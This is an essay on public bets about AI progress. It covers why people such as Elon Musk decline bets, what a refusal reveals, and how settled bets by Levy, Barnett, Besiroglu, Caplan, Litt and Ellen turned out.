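The best-known offers to bet on AI went to Elon Musk, who answered none of them. At the end of May 2022, he told Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey that AGI would most likely exist by 2029. Gary Marcus drafted a $100,000 bet against this the same week. Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched the stake, and other experts soon raised the pool to $500,000. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) gives the terms and describes AGI as AI with the power and flexibility of human intelligence. Musk would win if AI passed at least three of five tests. One was to cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen. The other four, on films, novels, bug-free code and computer-checked proofs, reappear in Marcus's later bet with Miles Brundage.

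In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. The next day Marcus, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, offered to bet $1 million against it, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, offered to raise the stake to $10 million. The Wall Street Journal asked Musk's staff about the bet and got no reply. Marcus then wrote, "If I were Elon, I wouldn't take the bet either." To win, Marcus and Hankejh would have needed only one example of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI couldn't. Marcus thought there were probably hundreds, perhaps millions.

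Musk's silence is weak evidence of how good his predictions were, although Wadhwa and Marcus argued that he should either take the 2022 bet or admit that his predictions were off-the-cuff hunches. He would have lost the 2024 bet. The 2022 bet would still be open, and his chances look much better than they did in 2022, because AI would need to pass only three of the five tests for him to win, and it can already produce major proofs that a computer has checked.

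### The case against people who refuse

The economist Alex Tabarrok made the classic argument for betting in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). A bet costs people who talk nonsense more than it costs people who know their subject, so willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed something similar for science in *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), where he imagines academics having to "put up or shut up" by backing their claims with at least token bets. In Bet On It's *The Silence of the Bets*, Bryan Caplan calls for a norm of betting that would clearly separate serious thinkers from frivolous ones. Econlib (2013) quotes his complaint that getting people who are wrong to bet "is like pulling teeth".

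As a case against someone who refuses, the argument has four steps:

1. Someone who believes a confident prediction expects to profit from a bet on it at suitable odds.
2. Someone who doesn't believe the prediction expects to lose that bet.
3. People usually accept bets that they expect to profit from.
4. A refusal therefore suggests that the speaker doesn't believe the prediction.

The first step holds only if the odds fit the claim. Hanson's example is Alfred Wegener, who proposed in 1915 that the continents move and died an outcast in 1930, decades before geologists accepted the idea. If Wegener had given his theory a 20% chance of being vindicated, he could have bet on it at 4 to 1, but he would have had to refuse an even-money bet. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, objected that people usually propose even money and seldom agree on anything else, so pressure to bet would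 discourage people from developing unlikely but valuable ideas.

The economist Tyler Cowen has a related worry that a duty to bet would act as a tax on ideas. In Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, Caplan replies that the duty would burden only people who think out loud and then refuse to back down after good criticism. His reply is fair if critics let speakers withdraw or soften a claim without mocking them.

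The second step is mostly sound, but someone might accept a losing bet for the publicity, or cancel the risk with another bet. Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* describes how the economist Noah Smith made bets with two people who each thought he was an idiot for accepting. He had arranged the bets so that he couldn't lose overall, so neither bet revealed what he believed.

The third step is the weakest. Tabarrok's argument supports the claim that people who bet usually mean what they say, but it doesn't follow that sincere people usually bet. Scott Sumner, who has so far chosen not to bet on his views, makes this point on Econlib with an example. A traveller could save money by rebooking a hotel room every time the price fell, but hardly anyone does, because the saving isn't worth the trouble.

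### Stakes that are too small or too large

Even $10 million was a trivial sum for Musk. His fortune in 2024 was around $200 billion, so the stake was 0.005% of it, equivalent to $5 for someone with $100,000. Neither winning nor losing the money would have made a difference to him. Only his reputation was at risk, so we can infer almost nothing about his confidence from the size of the stake.

For most people, a bet large enough to attract attention would be dangerously large. Suppose someone with $100,000 in savings thinks an event is 60% likely and is offered an even-money bet of $50,000 that it will happen. They would gain $10,000 on average, but most people would suffer more from losing half their savings than they would benefit from gaining the same amount. Economists often model this by assuming that every doubling of wealth is worth the same to a person. Under that assumption, taking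 the bet is as bad as losing about $3,300 for certain, so this person should refuse even if they sincerely believe their forecast. A $5,000 bet at the same odds would be worth taking.

Sumner gives both kinds of reason for not betting on the 2024 US election. Before the vote, he put Donald Trump's chance of winning at 75%, while he recalls that betting markets had it at 60% to 65%. He could have expected to profit from a bet, but a small win wasn't worth the effort of opening an account. A large bet would have risked his wife's money as well as his own, and he knew she wouldn't like him losing thousands of dollars on politics.

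### Suspicion of people who want to bet

*Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment, difficulty of using bets* points out that someone who offers you a bet may know something you don't. Suppose you give AI a 60% chance of passing some test this year, and a stranger offers you an even-money bet that it will fail. You think that half the people who make such offers have seen results that cut the chance to 30%, and that the other half are merely stubborn. Your estimate should now be 45%, the average of 30% and 60%, so you should decline the bet even though it would have looked profitable before the stranger offered it.

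The stranger should be just as suspicious if you accept eagerly. In 1982 the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general version of this result, the no-trade theorem. Two rational people will never agree on a bet if they start from the same assumptions, differ only in their private information and care only about the money. Each would treat the other's willingness as evidence that the bet is a bad one, and at least one would withdraw. People who do bet must therefore differ in their basic assumptions, enjoy betting, want attention or overrate their own judgement.

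Hanson describes a case where suspicion was clearly justified. From 1988 the astrophysicist Piers Corbyn bet on the weather against a British bookmaker that took its odds from the national weather service. Over one six-month period he won 80% of about 25 bets a month. Hanson thought it unfair that the weather service wouldn't take Corbyn seriously or make even token bets against him. The weather service was sensible to refuse to bet against someone with that record, but it was wrong to ignore what the record suggested about its own forecasts.

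This reasoning can justify an outsider's refusal to bet with an AI company's employee about the company's next model. It doesn't explain Musk's silence in 2024, when he ran his own AI company and probably had better private information than Marcus. It is also a weak excuse in most long-running arguments about AGI, where both sides have read the same evidence but interpret it differently.

### Terms that miss the point

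Many people refuse bets because of the wording. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of it, "I do think we're there." According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), neither of them defined AGI or gave a test for it. If Huang refused a bet on his claim, he might doubt it, or he might just define AGI more loosely than the challenger does.

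Caplan, who usually presses people to bet, defends a famous refusal in Bet On It's *Truth Serum*. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the prices of several raw materials would fall, and Simon won. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon 15 new bets on measures such as AIDS deaths and the amounts of firewood, farmland and wild fish per person. Simon refused them all, and critics said he lacked the courage of his convictions. He replied that his claim was about human welfare, and that it was as if he had predicted better performances at the next Olympics and his opponents wanted to bet on the weather or the state of the track.

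In 2021 the researchers Pierre Desroches, Vincent Geloso and Joanna Szurmak worked out that Simon would have lost eleven of the bets and won one. They couldn't settle the other three. He would have done very well on the measures of welfare he preferred, losing only on skin cancer. Life expectancy at birth, for example, rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 68.7 in 2004. He was right to think he would do badly on Ehrlich's terms, but this was no reason to doubt that he believed his own claim. He also said which measures he would accept, although he never turned them into a formal offer.

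Musk's critics could apply the same test to him. Marcus took Musk's 2024 prediction literally, so a single counterexample would have disproved it. Musk may have meant something weaker, such as AI that would beat any one person on most intellectual tasks. If so, his silence suggests that he didn't believe the prediction as he had worded it, but he may still have had a belief about AI's progress. He could have proposed a weaker version with his own list of tasks, much as Scott Alexander offered Freddie deBoer a later deadline.

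Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage shows that two people can fix problems with a bet's terms if they both want to. They drew the tasks from Marcus's 2022 and 2024 offers but left out cooking, driving and babysitting. They say they wanted to avoid depending on unpredictable advances in hardware and on areas Brundage had followed less closely. Brundage also accepted odds of ten to one in Marcus's favour, so his acceptance doesn't show that Musk should have taken a bet at even odds.

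### Payment, law and employers

Musk doesn't object to betting in general. *Elon Musk bet me $1 million* (Nolan, 2025) reports that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Musk bet the podcaster Sam Harris $1 million, against a $1,000 bottle of tequila, that the US would have fewer than 35,000 cases. At those odds, Musk needed to be about 99.9% sure to break even. Harris says he tried to raise the threshold to 3.5 million cases, but Musk told him he had lost his mind. A few weeks later, when the official count had reached 35,000 deaths, Harris texted Musk to ask whether 600,000 cases was more than 35,000. He says that Musk never answered and that their friendship ended there. Musk's representatives didn't respond to a request for comment.

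If Harris's account is right, Musk accepted a bet on a belief that was sincere but wildly wrong, so even accepting a bet shows only what someone believes. The story also shows why people worry about payment. A month before the story appeared, Sumner had named Musk as someone he might trust with a large bet, because anyone so famous would come under pressure to pay. Sumner also noted that people who always pay their debts are at a disadvantage when betting against a stranger, because they will pay if they lose but may not be paid if they win.

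Escrow would remove the risk of not being paid, though it ties up the money. Musk could easily have afforded to put his stake in escrow, and he could have insisted that Marcus do the same. Doubts about payment are therefore a better excuse for an ordinary person offered a bet by a stranger than for a billionaire offered one by a well-known opponent.

The law can also be an obstacle. In the 1990s Hanson wrote that betting was illegal in most of the world, with exceptions such as lotteries and horse racing. Many places have since loosened their rules, but someone may still not know whether a court would enforce a private bet with a person in another country. Legal uncertainty is a much weaker reason to refuse a bet through Long Bets, where both stakes are donations.

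Some employers discourage betting. During the 2012 US election campaign, the television presenter Joe Scarborough said the race was a toss-up and called the forecaster Nate Silver a "joke" for giving Barack Obama a 73.6% chance of winning. Silver offered him a $1,000 bet, later raised to $2,000, with the money going to the American Red Cross (The Week's *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet*). The bet was at even money, which was fair to Scarborough if he really thought the race was a toss-up. The public editor of the New York Times, which published Silver's work, called the offer inappropriate for a Times journalist. A reporter who followed that rule would refuse every bet, even on opinions they sincerely held.

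One argument for such a rule is that a bet gives a journalist an interest in the result. Tabarrok answered that Silver's model implied odds of three or four to one, and at those odds Silver should have been equally happy to take either side. A coin toss could decide his side, and the newspaper could wait until after the election to tell him which it was. He would then gain from accurate probabilities but have no reason to favour either candidate.

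### Other people's attention, and other kinds of stake

Famous people may refuse bets because accepting one invites many more. The economist Eli Dourado says in *Some points on betting* that he is often bombarded with belligerent challenges to his claims, and that Cowen, who had more than 20 times as many Twitter followers, must find it exhausting. Sumner says winning a bet against Musk would be a nightmare, because hostile readers would then demand bets on everything and taunt him whenever he refused. A reader replied that demanding money from such people would be a good way to quiet them. That might work, but someone would still have to negotiate the terms and collect the money. Other people dislike gambling or belong to a religion that forbids it.

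Cowen's main objection is that people have already made more important bets. He thinks that whom people marry, how much they spend and how they use their time show what they really believe. An AI researcher who has given up a university post to join a start-up has risked far more than a few thousand dollars.

Tabarrok replies that investments and careers reveal only a few coarse beliefs, because there are far more possible futures than assets to buy. Caplan adds that someone who owns an index fund is betting on economic policy, the strength of the economy and several other things at once. This reply is strong for AI timelines. Musk's AI company could succeed whether AI overtook every human in 2025 or in 2040, so his investment shows that he expects AI to be valuable but is weak evidence for any particular date.

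Marcus's long career as a sceptic suggests that he is sincere about the weaknesses of current AI, but readers can't infer from it what probability he gives to AGI by 2035.

### Attention now, little penalty later

A bold prediction attracts attention immediately. Marcus reproduces a post from 31 August 2026 in which Musk predicted superhuman AI by the end of 2027. The post got about 1.5 million views within days. Marcus complains that most journalists repeat such predictions without checking the speaker's record, and he thinks Musk's predictions help push up his companies' share prices. If the prediction fails, news of the failure will compete for attention with hundreds of newer predictions, some of them Musk's own.

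A bet sets a date on which somebody has a reason to remind the public of the prediction. For a rich and famous speaker, that is nearly all downside. Suppose Musk sincerely gave his 2024 prediction a 60% chance. Accepting Marcus's bet would have meant a 40% chance of a widely reported defeat and a 60% chance of winning money he didn't need. If the prediction had come true, he could have claimed a public victory without a bet. Refusing was the safer choice whether he was sincere or not, so it is hard to tell from his refusal which he was.

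Sceptics who call AGI a distant fantasy have similar incentives. Hanson complained in 1990 that academics in general gain more from telling a good story than from being right, and that the media favour scientists who exaggerate.

Offers to bet bring attention too. Marcus's newsletter had close to 10,000 views within a couple of hours of the 2022 offer. In 2024, 93% of the participants in a prediction market, including Marcus, expected Musk not to take the bet. An offer that nobody is likely to accept carries little risk, so it is weaker evidence of belief than a signed bet. Marcus's bet with Brundage is better evidence because Brundage accepted, so Marcus can lose.

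The psychologist Philip Tetlock found signs that the public rewards the wrong forecasters. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts over about two decades. The average expert did only slightly better than chance and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. The experts the media consulted most were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues. Experts who explained most events with one big idea did worse than those who combined many, but their simpler, bolder answers may well have made them more attractive to journalists.

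The finding is a correlation, so fame may not have caused the overconfidence. Journalists may have preferred people who were already overconfident. The finding also may not apply to AI. Todd's review found that company leaders, who are very famous, had predicted recent progress better than superforecasters, most of whom are little known. Fame is a reason to ask for a speaker's record, but it isn't enough to judge the speaker without one.

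### Whether accountability improves judgement

Defenders of betting also think it improves forecasts. Tabarrok argues that even small bets make people more careful and precise. Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), the political scientist John Bullock and colleagues offered Americans small payments for correct answers to factual questions, and the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers shrank sharply. Many people had apparently been giving answers that favored their party rather than stating what they believed.

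Accountability can improve predictions even without money at stake, but the timing matters. In an experiment that Tetlock and Jae Il Kim published in 1987, people read someone's answers to part of a personality test and predicted the remaining answers. Those who learned beforehand that they would have to justify their impressions predicted more accurately and judged better how confident to be. Those who learned this only after reading the answers did not improve in the same way.

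Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed many such experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). People thought more self-critically when they knew in advance that they would answer to a well-informed audience whose opinions they didn't know. They tended to agree with the audience when they knew what it wanted to hear, and to defend their position when they had already committed themselves.

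Marcus's open letter came after Musk had committed himself to a date in front of a vast audience that included many admirers. On this evidence, a public challenge at that stage was more likely to make him defend his prediction than reconsider it. Asking him for a probability before he named a date would have had a better chance of working.

In the most relevant experiment, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a tournament to different rules for ten months (*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, 2017). Those who had to answer for their results, their reasoning or both were more accurate than those who answered for neither. Judging people by their results improved accuracy more than judging them by their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But forecasters who had to explain their reasoning shared knowledge more usefully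 with others.

These participants had volunteered to make many forecasts and received regular scores, so the result supports tournaments and published track records better than it supports a single bet between public figures. Caplan's favourite example is even weaker evidence. Ehrlich, famous for predicting disaster, made 15 rather mild claims when he had to propose bets, and Caplan concludes that even the prospect of betting makes people more reasonable. Ehrlich may have become more careful, but he may also just have picked bets he could win.

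### A sceptic who won't bet

On a forum for effective altruists, one writer put the chance of AGI within the next decade at much less than 0.05%. Another user asked whether the writer would bet on this. The writer agreed in principle, but didn't know whether such bets were legal, how to make a loser pay, or why anyone would take the other side. The writer also had no spare money for "Internet stunts" in which a stranger might disappear with the stake.

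These common reasons for declining a bet are about as good for a sceptic as for an optimist of modest means. The writer would gladly accept large bets in which the other side paid if AGI hadn't arrived by January 2036, but doubted that a believer would agree. A believer may want the money first, because winnings might be worthless after AGI. In a similar discussion on the forum, a sceptic refused to pay first because that would mean lending money to a stranger for seven years.

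One of the writer's objections is that the judge could make a mistake. If the probability of AGI is 0.05%, a fair bet would require the writer to stake $1,999 to win $1. If the judge gives the wrong verdict 2% of the time, whichever side is right, the writer's chance of losing is about 2.05%. That is roughly 40 times the chance of AGI, and it makes the expected loss on the bet about $40. Someone can therefore sincerely believe that a probability is tiny and still be right to refuse a bet at the odds that would demonstrate that belief.

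But this is no reason to refuse less extreme odds. If the writer bet $1,000 at even money, they could still expect to make about $960 with the same careless judge, provided the loser paid. Some people would also take the other side. William MacAskill and his partners accepted a bet on explosive growth that pays them only afterwards, and someone who gives AGI a 60% chance by 2036 might do the same. The writer was also willing to bet on good intermediate signs of progress, but said it would take some effort to work out which ones to use. Until they propose some, the writer has done no more than Musk to make a bet possible.

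The writer has been more accountable than Musk in one respect, by publishing a probability and a rough deadline. If AGI arrives within the decade, that forecast will score at least as badly as the 0.05% chance Claude gave the effort that proved the Riemann hypothesis. Readers can hold the writer to that forecast without a bet, as long as they agree on what AGI means.

### How far a refusal should move a reader

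These ordinary reasons matter because they make refusals common among sincere people. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a speaker doesn't believe their own prediction. Suppose also that 90% of sincere speakers refuse a typical public bet, and 98% of insincere ones do. A refusal then raises the chance that the speaker is insincere only from 50% to 52%, which is 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.90).

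Accepting a bet would be much more informative. Only 2% of insincere speakers accept, compared with 10% of sincere ones, so an acceptance should lower the reader's suspicion of insincerity from 50% to 17%. Tabarrok can therefore be right that betting is a good sign of honest belief, even though refusing is weak evidence of dishonesty.

Nobody has measured these rates. The table shows how the answer changes if sincere people refuse less often and insincere people still refuse 98% of the time.

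| Sincere speakers who refuse | Suspicion after a refusal | Suspicion after an acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 52% | 17% |
| 50% | 66% | 4% |
| 20% | 83% | 2% |

The figures for acceptances are based on the assumption that insincere people rarely bet. But in some circles a bet brings status, and a commenter on the same forum distrusted public bets for that reason. Someone who had made a lot of money from repeated anonymous bets on AI would have impressed the commenter more. Caplan partly agrees, and in Bet On It's *What a Bet Shows* he concedes that most single bets are only slightly informative and that a long betting record shows much more.

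Repeated refusals can be weaker evidence than they seem because they may share a cause. Suppose someone would refuse a bet 90% of the time if a suspicion about them were false and 98% of the time if it were true. Ten independent refusals would then raise that suspicion from 50% to 70%. But someone who never bets for religious reasons will refuse all ten, so the refusals after the first add no evidence. Musk's silence about Marcus's three offers may likewise have a single cause, such as a habit of ignoring Marcus.

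A challenger can learn more by removing the excuses one at a time. For example, a challenger could let Musk choose his own definition of "smarter than any human", the odds, the judge and a charity to receive a modest stake held in escrow. A sincere person would have far fewer reasons to turn that down. Refusing every set of terms without suggesting others is more suspicious than ignoring one offer that an opponent wrote. Simon, by contrast, named measures he would accept, and Alexander named a year.

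People have fewer reasons to decline an unpaid forecast than a bet, because it puts no money at risk, needs no trust in a stranger, and is open to those who disapprove of gambling. The speaker only has to give a probability, a date and a definition. Some sincere people would still decline because they are busy or don't think in numbers. If 30% of sincere speakers and 80% of insincere ones declined, a reader who initially saw a 50% chance that a speaker was insincere should raise it to 73% after a refusal.

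## What settled AI bets have shown

In 1968 the Scottish chess champion David Levy bet the AI researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie that no computer program would beat him in a match within ten years. Others later joined McCarthy and Michie, and by 1978 Levy stood to win or lose £1,250. His opponents' prediction was modest by the standards of the time. In 1958 two of the founders of AI had predicted that a computer would be world champion by 1968, and Levy was well below world-champion level.

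In the deciding match, in late summer 1978, Levy lost one game to Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day, but won overall by 3½ points to 1½. Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in 1989, so he would have lost the bet if it had run for twenty-two years instead of ten. His win showed that McCarthy and Michie had expected too much by 1978, but not how many years off they were, since he would have won the same money whether a program could first beat him in 1979 or in 2079.

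### Seven milestones

Sceptics have done worse in recent bets. In April 2022 a forum post put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. Two researchers, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, thought this was far too high. They replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (Barnett and Besiroglu), which listed seven milestones and predicted that AI would reach at most one of them:

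- more than 80% on every subject in the exam test MMLU;
- more than 90% on the MATH contest problems, without a calculator;
- more than 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test;
- gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad;
- a training run for one model on a vast scale, for example with $1 billion worth of computing;
- a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away at about human speed;
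- Tesla cars that drove themselves with less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered even money with a deadline of the start of 2026, or three-to-one odds in their own favour with a deadline of the start of 2030. Two people accepted. One chose 2030 and risked $1,500 to win $500, so this person needed a 75% chance of seeing at least two milestones to break even on average.

A commenter objected that the offer didn't contradict the post. Someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance can consistently give two milestones less than a 75% chance, and so has no reason to accept the bet. The reply was that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who took AGI seriously should think them much more likely than 30%. That is fair, but it also means the bet was on a weaker claim than the one in dispute.

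Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Barnett didn't think he had lost yet, because although GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, he doubted it had passed 80% in all 57 subjects. He paid because he expected to lose, and because he thought even a win would probably rest on a technicality. Waiting wouldn't have changed the result, since by the start of 2026 AI had passed 90% on MATH and reached the gold-medal standard at the olympiad.

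In a comment under Barnett and Besiroglu's offer, Barnett found poor reasoning behind almost every milestone. Scores on MMLU were already on course to pass 90% within a few years. The computing power behind the largest models had been doubling every six months, a 128-fold increase over three and a half years. About 80% of the MATH problems needed only routine methods, and programs could pass the APPS tests without being correct. Most drivers cover far more than 100,000 miles in a lifetime. He still thought they had been right about the dishes. Barnett apparently also commented on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that his timelines were too long and that he hadn't noticed he would lose unless progress slowed down a lot.

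One reader told Barnett that he should now accept the original claim about three to seven years. He declined. Over two years, his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025. His median for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 only to 2047, because he still expected regulation, wars and other setbacks to delay it. His opponents had shown that AI would soon pass hard tests, but many people who expected that did not expect catastrophe by 2029, so the result couldn't settle the larger question.

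### Caplan's exams

By then Barnett had also taken the optimistic side of a bet with Bryan Caplan. ChatGPT had earned a D on Caplan's labour economics midterm, and Caplan believed that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of what was promised. In January 2023 he bet Barnett $500 that no AI would earn an A on at least five of his six latest midterms by 30 January 2029 (*AI Bet!*, Caplan, 2023). Caplan would grade the exams, and Barnett could appeal to Alex Tabarrok if a grade seemed unfair.

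Caplan had expected AI to earn a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. Three months after the bet, GPT-4 took the same midterm and scored 73 out of 100, and 60 was enough for an A. Only three students had done better. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me." He wondered whether the model had seen his answers in its training data, so he gave it an exam from a brand-new course. Caplan reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it got the highest score in the class.

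He had publicly conceded the argument based on his own grading, but he didn't concede the bet in 2023 because he still saw a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck. That estimate is reasonable, since an AI with a 90% chance of an A on each exam, independently, would fall short of five As about 11% of the time. Traders on Manifold later gave him a 7% chance.

Barnett writes in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that Caplan had won 24 bets in a row before this one. Someone who always bets against dramatic change, and is right 95% of the time, has a 29% chance of winning 24 in a row (0.95²⁴). A commenter on Caplan's first post pointed out that this method misses every technology that does transform the world until the change is obvious. A long winning streak in ordinary bets is therefore poor evidence about how the bettor will judge an exceptional case.

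### Two probabilities for olympiad gold

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet no money on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but their disagreement is the easiest to score because both gave probabilities. In late 2021, while debating whether AI progress would be smooth, Christiano put the chance of gold by 2025 at no more than 8% and Yudkowsky put it at no less than 16%. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold, according to the AI Forecast Ledger.

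Yudkowsky had given AI at least twice the chance of winning gold that Christiano had. A reader who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about 67% to 33%. If AI had failed, the ratio would have been only 1.1 in Christiano's favour (92% to 84%). Neither man had expected gold, but Yudkowsky's forecast was closer. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in the contest by 2025. Google's and OpenAI's systems both failed on the sixth and hardest problem that year, so that forecast did well. A single event with odds of two to one is far too little evidence to settle whether AI progress is smooth.

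### Litt, Besiroglu and the *Annals of Mathematics*

Besiroglu took the optimistic side in his next bet. On 9 March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, mocked AI hype on X. In the discussion that followed, Litt said that AI would probably do high-quality mathematical research within the next couple of decades. Besiroglu expected it sooner and proposed a bet. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Litt would pay $750 if, by 2030, AI could write a paper worthy of the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, and would otherwise receive $250. Litt needed a 75% chance of winning to break even on average. He thought AI would quite likely be involved in such a paper by then, but was quite unlikely to produce one alone.

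*Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) set out the terms. The best models of March 2030 had to be able to write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals* published in 2025. They would get no detailed mathematical guidance and at most $100,000 of computing per paper, roughly what the bettors thought it cost to have a top mathematician write one. Litt, the judge, explained that AI would have to show a repeatable ability, although a single feat such as proving the Riemann hypothesis on its own should also count. If the result was unclear, he intended to give the win to Besiroglu.

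Letting one side judge a bet is usually a bad idea, but it worked here because Litt had said in advance that doubtful cases would go against him.

Some traders who discussed the bet thought AI would need enormous abilities to win it. One put AI's chance of winning below 10%, because current models kept making serious mistakes on any question that was "not in some sense standard". Another thought a win for Besiroglu would practically mean that a singularity was under way. At $100,000 each, the roughly 40 papers the *Annals* publishes in a year would cost $4 million. A company could buy a hundred times as many for $400 million, and the trader guessed that those papers would be worth more than all the mathematics humans do in a year.

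Litt changed his mind in stages. In July 2025, just after the olympiad gold, he asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly near and answered "Obviously not", in a comment that Willison (2025) quotes. He noted that contestants spend about an hour and a half on an olympiad problem, while good research takes months or years. But he allowed that AI might soon overcome the remaining obstacles. In an interview that Epoch AI published in early 2026, he still thought that models were "just not that good" at number theory and algebraic geometry, his own fields. They mostly looked for a similar result in the literature and added a step or two. He doubted that AI had raised mathematicians' productivity by more than a percent or two.

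In February 2026 Litt wrote that he now expected to lose the bet. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes his admission that he had misjudged even the models that already existed. He thought the misjudgment had shown more in the tone of his comments than in their content, which had been cautious. The tone matters because a reader may remember the mockery about flowers and forget the estimate of a couple of decades.

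In May, an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. On 1 August the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (OpenAI), and each result in it solved a long-standing open problem or made substantial progress on one. Litt conceded within days, three and a half years before the deadline, although the *Annals* had not accepted any paper by an AI. He said the event he had bet against still hadn't happened, but he expected it "very soon".

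He gave Be Giant three reasons for his mistake. He had expected AI to do mathematics in a more human way, so he assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. In fact, the high-quality work models were doing in August covered only a "fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do. He had also noticed in 2025 that the models knew far more than any human but still did poor research, and concluded that they lacked some necessary abilities. They acquired some of these more easily than he expected, and others turned out to be unnecessary because the models' superhuman strengths could make up for them.

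The first reason affects what Besiroglu's win means. Litt had described the bet as an imperfect proxy for whether the best models were better at research than top mathematicians. If AI can write some kinds of *Annals* papers but not most, Besiroglu can win even though the best models are not better at research than top mathematicians. Litt and the trader who expected a singularity had both assumed that an AI able to write one such paper could write all the others.

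The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Mowshowitz describes came three months after Litt conceded the bet. Litt had given that proof as his example, although the bet required AI to work alone and Claude had a human partner. Nobody could now argue that AI was doing worse than Litt feared and that he had therefore conceded too soon.

### A crash that revenue couldn't show

Not every bettor who lost had doubted AI's abilities. In May 2025 Remmelt Ellen, a campaigner against AI companies, bet $5,000 against $25,000 from the forecaster Marcus Abramovitch that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Under the terms in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025), Ellen needed at least two of three things to happen:

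| Company | Ellen needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Revenue below $1.6 billion in 2025 or 2026 | $13.1 billion in 2025 |
| Anthropic | Revenue below $400 million in 2025 or 2026 | About $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone |
| Nvidia | Data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion in any quarter | About $51 billion in the quarter to October 2025 |

The Anthropic figure, from A Letter a Day (2026), is twelve times the threshold for a whole year. By early spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each earned more than the thresholds for both years, so even if all their customers had then left, Ellen could have met only the Nvidia condition. Abramovitch asked for payment.

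Ellen needed a 16.7% chance of winning to break even. When he signed, he thought he had about a one in four chance, which made the bet worth $2,500 to him on average. Eleven days later he had lowered his estimate to one in eight, which meant an average loss of $1,250, but he said he would stick to the deal. Abramovitch had put Ellen's chance at about 4%, mainly to allow for a company collapsing through fraud or internal turmoil.

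Ellen clearly misjudged this bet and lost the $5,000, but the bet hardly tested his main view. He expected a crash by 2029, not 2026, so he could still be right about it. He thought it would most likely come as a fall in investment, while customers largely kept paying for their subscriptions. When a reader asked how that fit criteria that required revenue to fall by at least half, Ellen answered that the revenue figures were only an indirect measure of his view. He had first suggested measures of investment, but Abramovitch didn't want to lose because of interest rates or tariffs, and Ellen had to give way on the criteria to get such long odds.

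### Who is missing from the list

| Bet | Sceptical side | Deadline | Result for the sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1968 | Levy | 1978 | Won |
| Olympiad gold, 2021 (no money) | Christiano, at 8% against 16% | 2025 | Less accurate |
| Seven milestones, 2022 | Barnett and Besiroglu | 2026 or 2030 | Conceded in 2023 |
| Economics exams, 2023 | Caplan | 2029 | Expected to lose within three months |
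| *Annals* papers, 2025 | Litt | 2030 | Conceded in August 2026 |
| Market crash, 2025 | Ellen | End of 2026 | Lost by spring 2026 |

Since 2021 the sceptical side has done worse in every settled bet on the list. Most forecasters in the tournaments also expected too little from AI. But the bets are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they were hardly independent. Barnett and Besiroglu each appear twice, and the people who bet against AI on tests, exams and research papers lost for much the same reason, that language models improved faster than they expected.

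The list also contains only bets that somebody accepted. If Musk had taken Gary Marcus's offer in 2024, a sceptic would have won the largest bet on it. The most extreme optimists are missing because they didn't bet, and so are sceptics who say that AI will never do something but won't name a test. Barnett was surprised that so few people had accepted his offer in 2022, since anyone who knew the tests could have seen how weak his side was. When a reader suggested that people with short timelines might not really believe them, Barnett answered that few had studied the tests closely enough to notice the weakness.

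Timing also favours optimists, because usually only they can win before the deadline. If sceptics will eventually win seven of ten such bets signed in 2025, the list of settled bets at the end of 2026 might still show two wins for optimists and none for sceptics. The crash bet could end early in the other direction only because a company can't lose revenue it has already earned.

Most of these bets, like most tournament questions, were about things that are easy to measure, which is where AI has improved fastest. A commenter on Caplan's bet doubted that exam results would mean anything for the skills people need at work. None of the six bets was about whether AI could do most people's jobs. A run of losses for sceptics is therefore good evidence that they underestimated AI on tests and in mathematics, but much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive.

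### When the dates decide

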